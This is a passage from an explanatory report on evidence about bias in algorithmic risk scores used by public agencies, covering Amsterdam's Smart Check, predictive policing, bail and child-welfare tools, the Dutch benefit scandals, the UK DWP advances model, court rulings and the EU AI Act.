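They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. They gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases.

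For example, suppose the records contain 100 non-Western files, 60 of them worth investigating, and 100 Western files, 40 of them worth investigating. A standard method counts each non-Western file worth investigating as 0.83 of a case and each other non-Western file as 1.25. For Western files it swaps the two weights. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 50 per cent, so an input's link to nationality no longer helps the model predict which files are worth investigating.

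This is a sensible correction if the original difference came from biased investigations. If the difference was real, the model loses accurate information. Past investigations can't show which was the case, so choosing the weights requires a judgement about whether those investigations were biased.

In tests, the repair almost eliminated the nationality gap in wrongful flags, and the model seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as one would expect from the theorems. Parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city hadn't noticed because it never tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could also leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing.

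The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a score. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's pattern. The city said in its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

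### The 2023 pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. An enforcement worker first checked whether each flagged application merited an investigation. A colleague then investigated, and a third employee made the final decision.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also referred more people for investigation than the old process had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted it.

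Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which fits the mismatch between the training cases and real applications. The city could have fixed that by raising it. The reversal is harder to explain. The mix of applicants may have changed, or the new weights may have overcorrected for nationality, though an overcorrection wouldn't directly explain the change for women.

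Chance may also have contributed to the difference. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent difference would be about 18 people, which could easily be luck. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the rate of wrongful flags were higher.

Accounts also differ on how well the pilot compared the model with people. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the pilot shows that the model failed to meet the city's standard, but not that it was more biased than staff would have been on those files.

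In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year to refine the model.

Applications then went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to human review was also a decision. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Even if the model was no more biased than the caseworkers, the city had little reason to keep it, because it was expensive, found no more errors and led to more investigations.

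The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the model from the start. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agreed that the old system discriminated too. In her view, a fairer comparison of the old system and the model would not have settled whether the city should look for suspects this way at all.

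### Patrol maps by analysts and by algorithm in Los Angeles

The simulations of PredPol's formula could not show how officers behave when they get its predictions. In Los Angeles, Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on days with algorithmic maps and days with maps drawn by human analysts. The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the algorithm separately marked 20 boxes where they expected burglaries and car crime. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know whether the analyst or the algorithm had made it.

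The table shows how arrests in each division were divided among the three groups that Brantingham and colleagues studied.

| Division and source of map | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill, analyst | 11.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% |
| Foothill, algorithm | 10.8% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| North Hollywood, analyst | 14.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| North Hollywood, algorithm | 14.9% | 57.5% | 27.6% |
| Southwest, analyst | 66.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
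| Southwest, algorithm | 67.3% | 30.0% | 2.7% |

The differences are small and not statistically significant. With more than 10,000 arrests in total, this is good evidence that switching maps for a day did not noticeably change the racial make-up of arrests across a division.

But patrols in 20 small boxes can have only a limited effect on a whole division, so arrests inside the boxes are a more sensitive test. After an adjustment for North Hollywood's unequal numbers of days, there were 169 arrests in the boxes on the analysts' days and 326 on the algorithm's. The Black share of arrests was 49 per cent on the analysts' days and 56 per cent on the algorithm's. This difference was not statistically significant either, but there were too few arrests to rule out a substantial shift.

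Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's success in finding places with more crime:

| Division | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

This explanation is plausible because the software was designed to find such places. However, the count covers every type of offence, including those that police discover on patrol. If many of the recorded crimes were discovered this way, the adjustment would be misleading, because more policing could raise both arrests and recorded crimes and leave the ratio unchanged.

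The trial did not count stops or searches, which are far more common than arrests. It also used arrests on the analysts' days as the standard for judging the algorithm. If police already arrested Black and Latino residents more often than their offending warranted, an algorithm that preserved the pattern would pass the test. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after the algorithm has been used for a long time, which was the main concern in the feedback simulations. Switching daily between the algorithm and analysts is poorly suited to studying this, because crimes recorded on one kind of day can influence later maps for both.

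Brantingham and Mohler also worked on the 2015 study that first described the trial, and the R Street Institute notes that several of the study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, but the figures were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better. A randomised trial of a different predictive model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. If such software prevents little extra crime, a city has less reason to accept even a small risk of more unequal policing.

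### Bail decisions

The strongest case for algorithms comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases and compared its choices with those of judges. Because they could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Among the defendants lenient judges had released, they used the model to hypothetically detain the riskiest until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then check how the remaining defendants had behaved.

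In one simulation, following the model's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without raising crime. The model could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities in detention.

"Crime" in these estimates mainly means failing to appear in court. That label depends less on police patrols than rearrest does, because courts record absences themselves. But people may miss a hearing because they can't get time off work or pay for transport. The estimates also assume that judges follow the ranking, though in practice they can ignore it.

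Kentucky began requiring risk scores in bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. After accounting for differences in regional trends, Stevenson found no change in racial disparities in detention. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), also about Kentucky, found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The same score could therefore lead to different treatment even if it was equally accurate for both groups.

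Judges sometimes have good reasons to override a risk score, such as information the model lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested how often overrides lead to better decisions. They found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better. A ban on overrides would improve most judges' decisions in this setting but would discard the judgement of the best ones. If the recorded outcomes are biased, some overrides that look like errors may have corrected mistakes in the score.

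### Allegheny County's family screening tool

Child-protection agencies offer the most direct evidence on how officials use scores. Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. The tool rates each report from 1 to 20 using records from child protection, courts, jail and other county services, but it does not use race.

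The developers trained the first version to predict both a new report about the child and the child's removal from home. Later versions predict only removal, because a high score for new reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as the county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Removal is a more serious outcome, but it still depends on decisions by caseworkers and courts.

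A score above 17 triggers an investigation if any child is aged 16 or under, unless a supervisor approves an exception. Investigators don't see the score. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to see what changed after the tool was introduced.

Before the county adopted the tool, screeners chose to investigate reports involving Black children about 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Among reports that would have had the same score, the gap was 6 points. After the tool was introduced, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points, and the racial gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change was in reports with high scores, which the county now investigated by default.

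Use of the tool was not randomised, so another reform or a change in which families were reported could have contributed to the results. To check the result for removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison, because state law requires the county to investigate them whatever the score. The racial gap in removals still narrowed in neglect cases relative to abuse cases. They could not check the result for investigations this way, because the county investigates every abuse report.

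False positive and false negative rates also fell for both groups. But the study measured these errors by later removals, so an unjustified removal would count as a correct prediction. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped write the tool's technical documentation, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* by Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), so the evaluation is not independent.

An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, found higher investigation rates for Black families under the tool and higher scores for households with disabled residents. The racial finding is compatible with the fall in the racial gap that Rittenhouse and colleagues measured. If a gap of 11 points shrinks by 3.3, screeners still investigate Black families more often, by nearly 8 points. The tool can therefore improve on the previous process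 and still leave a large disparity. The disability finding is a separate objection that can't be assessed by comparing racial groups.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers reviewed reports concerning 4,681 children. The trial randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to the teams or withheld, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The score predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, but the teams were free to ignore it.

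Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the agency did not create, and so avoided much of the circularity of judging the tool by the agency's own decisions. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but a broader index of harm, which combined six types of hospital visit, showed a statistically significant fall.

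Teams investigated about 30 per cent of children whether or not they could see the scores, and seeing the scores didn't lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. The improvement came from better choices of children who were in danger for other reasons. Teams that saw the scores mentioned family structure and recent changes more often in their notes, so the score may have saved them time on summarising a family's history and left more for the new allegation. Any prominent reminder of that history might also have helped.

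The results on inequality are less certain. The estimates suggest that scores narrowed gaps in harm between racial, ethnic, sex and income groups by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after finding a problem with a software command.

When teams did not see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children. When they saw the scores, the gap nearly vanished. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 children. The result suggests that a low score can correct exaggerated suspicion, but it needs to be tested in a county with more Black families.

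Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They could not test this in a trial because the law did not allow automatic decisions. By their estimate, the agency would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more disproportionately than social workers did without the score. The score could therefore increase inequality if it alone determined whom to investigate, even though it could reduce inequality when social workers used it as advice.

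A second randomised study found that officials did respond to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors had a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and offered them more services, and reports of maltreatment later fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. This is reassuring because the tool changed decisions, but it doesn't show that the score reduced disparities.

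### What caseworkers say about the scores

Trials can show that a risk score changed decisions without showing how. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 after they first discussed a case.

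Caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with them and paid little attention to mid-range ones. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually argued that it was wrong, saying for instance that it gave too much weight to old reports or couldn't take account of a recent divorce. Sometimes they were right, because the model did not use the new allegation. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant relationship between scores and decisions overall.

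The meetings took place soon after the county introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, so their habits may have changed since. The study also did not measure racial disparities. But it shows why a fairness test of a model can be a poor guide to its effects. If caseworkers ignore most scores, the model may have little effect, whether it is biased or accurate. Caseworkers may also find it easier to dismiss a low score for a family they already distrust, but the study was not designed to test this.

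An agency can give the score more influence by making investigation the default, as Allegheny County did for high scores. A default leaves less room for caseworkers' prejudice, but it also lets any bias in the score affect decisions more directly. The Colorado trial suggests that a score could instead prompt staff to look at a case more carefully and still decide for themselves. Staff need time to do this. The Colorado teams discussed each report together, but a benefits office that buys a score to save staff time may not be able to do the same.

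## Official inquiries, agencies' own tests and court rulings

Outside researchers usually depend on what an agency chooses to release, but a parliamentary committee can question ministers under oath, a regulator can inspect an agency's systems, and the agency can reopen closed cases. In Michigan, a computer system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud over two years without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong, as Gilman recounts in *Code and Consequences* (2026). No outsider could have calculated that figure, because it required going back through the case files.

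However, each official body answers only the questions within its remit. A privacy regulator rules on how an agency used data, and a court rules on the claims the parties brought. The 93 per cent figure, for instance, shows that Michigan's accusations were mostly false, but not whether they fell more heavily on one group than another.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, the model was trained on earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect.

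In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority used nationality directly, whereas the invented benefits office inferred ethnicity from postcodes and rents. The tax authority didn't need to use nationality, because a foreign parent who lives lawfully in the Netherlands can qualify for the allowance. Staff had also used nationality to search for organised fraud. In 2018 the tax authority still held records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, years after it should have deleted them. In December 2021 the regulator fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory data processing.

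The regulator could establish this because it had access to the authority's systems and staff. But it was investigating the use of personal data, so it didn't calculate how much foreign nationality raised a score, or how often the model was wrong about Dutch parents compared with foreign parents.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, describes the rules and decisions that made being flagged by the model so harmful. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who received €10,000 and could account for only €400 of a €500 contribution could have to repay all €10,000. Staff also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them a normal repayment plan. The country's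 highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Many victims did not come to the authority's attention through the score. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had stopped the allowances of 232 families because it suspected the childcare agency they all used. Removing nationality from the model would not have helped those families, but a law that let officials reclaim only the unproven €100 would have helped nearly all the victims.

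Parents fell tens of thousands of euros into debt, and some lost their homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands found that authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2021. It compared affected families with similar families outside the scandal and found no sign that the scandal had raised the average risk of a child-protection order, though this can't rule out an effect in particular families.

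The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, out of nearly 70,000 who had applied. Parents qualify because the authority treated them unfairly, whether or not the model had flagged them, so these numbers do not measure the algorithm's effect, although they are sometimes cited that way.

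### Student grants and three neutral criteria

The Dutch education agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. Students got a higher score if they were young, attended a vocational school instead of a university, or lived close to their parents. The profile did not include nationality or ethnicity.

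DUO's fraud profile flagged students with a migration background more often because they more often attend vocational education and live near their parents. Each criterion had a plausible rationale. For example, a student who claims to have moved two streets away may have had less reason to move than one who now studies across the country. But DUO had never shown that the criteria predicted fraud well enough to justify the difference. In March 2024, after an investigation by the consultancy PwC, the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. The Data Protection Authority reached a similar conclusion that November.

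Officials had chosen the criteria, so this was a fixed rule, not a model trained on old cases. The official finding of material discrimination still belongs with the evidence on risk scores because the rule was formally neutral and in real use.

The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students because the agency had selected them unlawfully. It did not try to work out which of them had really been living with their parents, so some who broke the rules will also get their money back.

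### The UK's test of Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants can wait up to six weeks for their first payment, and many ask for an advance, which they repay from later payments. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model, trained on past requests, to pick out the advances most likely to be fraudulent. A member of staff then approves the advance, refuses it or asks for more evidence. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together much of this history from 51 freedom of information requests, seven of which DWP answered in full.

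One of those requests produced a "fairness analysis" from February 2024, DWP's first published test of the model in live use. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred to staff and in what staff decided. DWP did not analyse race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. It still concluded that it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", because a human always makes the decision.

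DWP blacked out the details, saying they could help people game the system. Readers could not tell which age groups the model referred more often, how it treated different nationalities, whether it referred disabled people more or less often than others, or how large the disparities were. The model scores almost a million requests a year, so even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

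In July 2025 DWP published a second test, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), with the figures left in. It covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. The table gives ratios between each group and its comparison group. A referral counts as correct if staff refused the advance.

| Group | Comparison group | Referred by the model | Referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
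| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred claimants aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1 per cent of the data, so the result for people aged 55 to 65 is more important. The model referred them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and those referrals were correct only a little more than half as often, so it probably overestimates their risk. Officials had earlier attributed a bias towards older claimants to fraudsters pretending to be over 25 to get a higher rate. If that were the main reason here, referrals of older people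 should have been correct at least as often as other referrals.

The results for nationality resemble those in the dispute over COMPAS. Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were correct about equally often, but a non-UK national was at least 2.27 times as likely to face a needless referral. DWP accepted that this inconsistency needed attention and promised to retrain the model.

### How DWP judged its own results

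DWP calls a result "good" when the two ratios point in the same direction. The model passed this test for couples because it referred them less often than single claimants and those referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. This is the largest gap in accuracy that DWP found, apart from the one for the tiny group aged 66 and over. If 30 per cent of referrals of single claimants were correct, the figure for couples would be about 7 per cent, and the model would needlessly refer couples about 10 per cent more often than single claimants, although it refers them less often overall.

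The results also depend on staff decisions. Reviewers don't know whether a request came from the model or from a random control group, which guards against deferring to the computer. But their own prejudices could still make referrals of non-UK nationals look more accurate than they are.

The control group includes requests that the model rated as low risk, so with a large enough sample, DWP could estimate how often the model misses fraud and how often it flags innocent people in each group of claimants. It has published only an overall comparison, in which the model identified fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection.

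DWP said age was the only protected characteristic it could test. Fewer than 70 per cent of the people the model flagged had given usable answers to DWP's voluntary equality questions. DWP also described nationality as "referenced in the Equality Act 2010" but not a protected characteristic. This is wrong, because section 9 of the Act defines race to include nationality. The disparity by nationality is also the one most likely to lead to a legal challenge.

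The size of the model's benefit matters because DWP would have to show that the model was proportionate if someone brought a claim of indirect discrimination. In a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25 alone. Schofield, the department's most senior official, credited its wider set of controls with preventing far more fraud. DWP would not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

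The burden on most legitimate claimants is small too. When staff approved a request for an advance that the model had flagged, the median delay was one day. This figure excludes anyone whom staff wrongly refused an advance.

### Inputs that only officials can see

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who have stayed in the UK since Brexit, opened a narrower inquiry into the same model after hearing concerns that it singled out certain nationalities. DWP let IMA staff visit and see classified material. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that this evidence satisfied the IMA that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA closed the inquiry in August 2026.

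This is useful evidence that outsiders could not have obtained, but they cannot check it. It suggests that DWP, unlike the Dutch tax authority, did not use nationality directly. But it does not establish the IMA's conclusion that EU citizens were not at "any increased risk" of disadvantage from the model. DWP's own test shows that a model can leave out nationality and still refer non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. That ratio covers all foreign nationals. DWP has not published the figure for EU citizens, which could be higher or lower.

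### Press claims about particular groups

Some press reports went well beyond what DWP had released. The Justice Gap's *AI fraud detection system under fire for bias against vulnerable groups* said the February 2024 analysis had found that the model flagged single parents nearly twice as often as other groups and disproportionately targeted disabled people, and that ethnic minorities faced "heightened scrutiny".

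The claim about ethnic minorities can't come from that analysis, because DWP had not examined race. It may be based on the nationality result, but many people from ethnic minorities are British, and many foreign nationals in the UK are white. The released version could not support the third claim, about disability, either, because DWP had blacked out the direction of that result. In the 2025 figures, the model referred people who reported an illness about a third as often as others. This weakens the claim but doesn't disprove it, because DWP warns that reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled in law.

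The 2025 tables have no figures for parents. They imply that, among claimants with and without children, the model referred single people about 1.2 times as often as couples, well short of twice as often. The published evidence is strongest for foreign nationals and people over 55, groups that got much less attention.

DWP made such mistakes more likely by withholding the direction and size of each disparity in 2024, which left journalists more to guess at. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias", which is too broad because the results favour some groups and disadvantage others. The campaign group's call for DWP to stop using any tool with disparities the department can't explain is better justified.

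### An answer to Parliament and a new live test

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The minister's reply on 22 October gave none of these figures and said that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

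The reply may be literally true. DWP had earlier said, in response to a freedom of information request, that the advances model does not flag claims for fraud investigation. It said the model flags a "high risk of incorrectness" and a caseworker then decides what to do. But in its 2025 assessment, DWP calls the model a "fraud prevention control" and counts refused advances as confirmed fraud. The reply also left out that DWP scores almost a million requests a year and had already published some of the rates the MP asked for.

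On 19 November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that staff use these reviews to check whether claimants are getting the right amount, and that they can find underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. DWP said that staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

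More is at stake in these reviews than in decisions about advances, because they concern a household's regular income and Big Brother Watch expects DWP to review more than two million people by the end of the decade. The group says DWP's analyses of earlier pilot models also found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. If DWP tests the new model as it tested the old one, it will again be unable to report results by race or sex. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could fix much of this by asking a random sample of claimants for their ethnicity and sex, explaining why, and keeping the answers out of the model.

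### SyRI and the right to private life

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from several agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The District Court of The Hague ruled against it on 5 February 2020. Galdón-Clavell notes that the court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Two other sources misstate the basis for the ruling. The Justice Gap describes SyRI as "ruled discriminatory", and Currie and Spring write that the court found it unlawful for over-targeting immigrants.

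The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. This was largely because the government would not disclose the risk model or how it worked, so neither the court nor the residents could check the model. The judges mentioned the danger that SyRI might link people to fraud because of low income or a migration background, since the government had used it in poor districts, but they made no finding that this had happened.

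In challenges to other systems, the ruling supports an argument that an agency can't run a secret model on large amounts of personal data. It is much less useful against a model like France's, whose developers have published the code and whose critics object to its effect on poor families.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa introduced a monthly grant for people with no income in 2020. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online, and an automated system checked their bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated the target group at 18.3 million people. The same regulations lowered the income limit, so automation probably did not cause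 the whole decline.

One rule treated any bank deposit as income, even if it was a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. In January 2025 the High Court declared the online-only requirement and the automated checks unconstitutional, relying on the rights to social security and equality. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026.

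Like Robodebt, the system matched databases and applied a fixed rule, so the ruling does not concern bias that a model learned from past records. It shows that a court can reject an automated check for excluding people who qualify, without first comparing error rates between racial groups. However, the ruling is weak authority for that principle until the appeal is settled.

### Two courts on untested scores

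In the United States, Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin judge's use of his COMPAS risk score at sentencing. COMPAS had rated him as high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis claimed a violation of due process, not racial discrimination. He argued that the secret formula prevented him from checking the score's accuracy, that the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and that it took account of his sex.

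In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but barred judges from using the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. Any report that contains a score must also include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that the score relies on group data, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

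These warnings are a weak remedy, because a judge who reads that a score may be too high for Black defendants still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4. The court held only that a judge could consider the score alongside other evidence without violating Loomis's right to due process. It did not find COMPAS fair, though the ruling is sometimes cited as if it had.

In *Ewert v. Canada*, which Canada's Supreme Court decided in June 2018, a Métis prisoner named Jeffrey Ewert objected to five tools that the prison service used to assess his psychopathy and risk of reoffending. Developers had tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had known since 2000 of concerns that they might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but it had kept using them without finding out whether they were.

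The court ruled that this breached a statute that requires the service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. It did not find that the tools were biased. Ewert's constitutional claims, including his equality claim, failed because he had not produced enough evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

The outcome depended heavily on who had to produce the evidence. Ewert lost his equality claim, which required him to prove a difference that he had no data to measure, but won under the statute, which required the prison service to show that it had made reasonable efforts to check for one. Requiring agencies to show that they have checked would suit risk scores well, because agencies usually hold the records that claimants and defendants need. But an agency could meet this duty by testing a score carefully and then keep using it even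 if it harms one group more than another.

### What the EU AI Act bans and regulates

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans a few practices outright and classes many others as high-risk, which developers and agencies may use if they meet certain requirements. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Field | Banned | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Social benefits | Scoring people on their behaviour or personal traits over time, if this leads to disproportionate treatment or to harm in an unrelated context | Systems that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them |
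| Health care | No specific ban, though the ban on social scoring applies | Systems that assess eligibility for public health services or set priorities among emergency patients, and many medical devices |
| Public safety | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Police systems that assess a person's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim, where no ban applies |

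Because of the word "solely", police may still use a score that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also concerns predictions about people, so it generally doesn't cover software like PredPol that ranks places. The policing entries on the high-risk list mostly concern individuals too, so such software may fall outside both sets of rules.

Benefit-fraud scores are also hard to classify. A system that reclaims money from a claimant is clearly high-risk. An agency might argue that a score which only selects files for checking does not assess eligibility, much as Sweden's agency argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but not if they profile individuals, so the agency would have to argue instead that the list of high-risk uses does not cover its score.

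The EU AI Act does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. The Dutch student-grant profile would therefore probably fall outside the Act, and so would a European version of Robodebt.

Developers of systems that do count as high-risk must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep records and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Under strict conditions, developers may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. That could help agencies like the invented benefits office, which deleted its data on ethnicity.

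Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that a simplification package agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. The bans apply in the meantime, as do laws on discrimination and data protection, which were enough for the Dutch regulator to act against both the childcare model and the student-grant checks.
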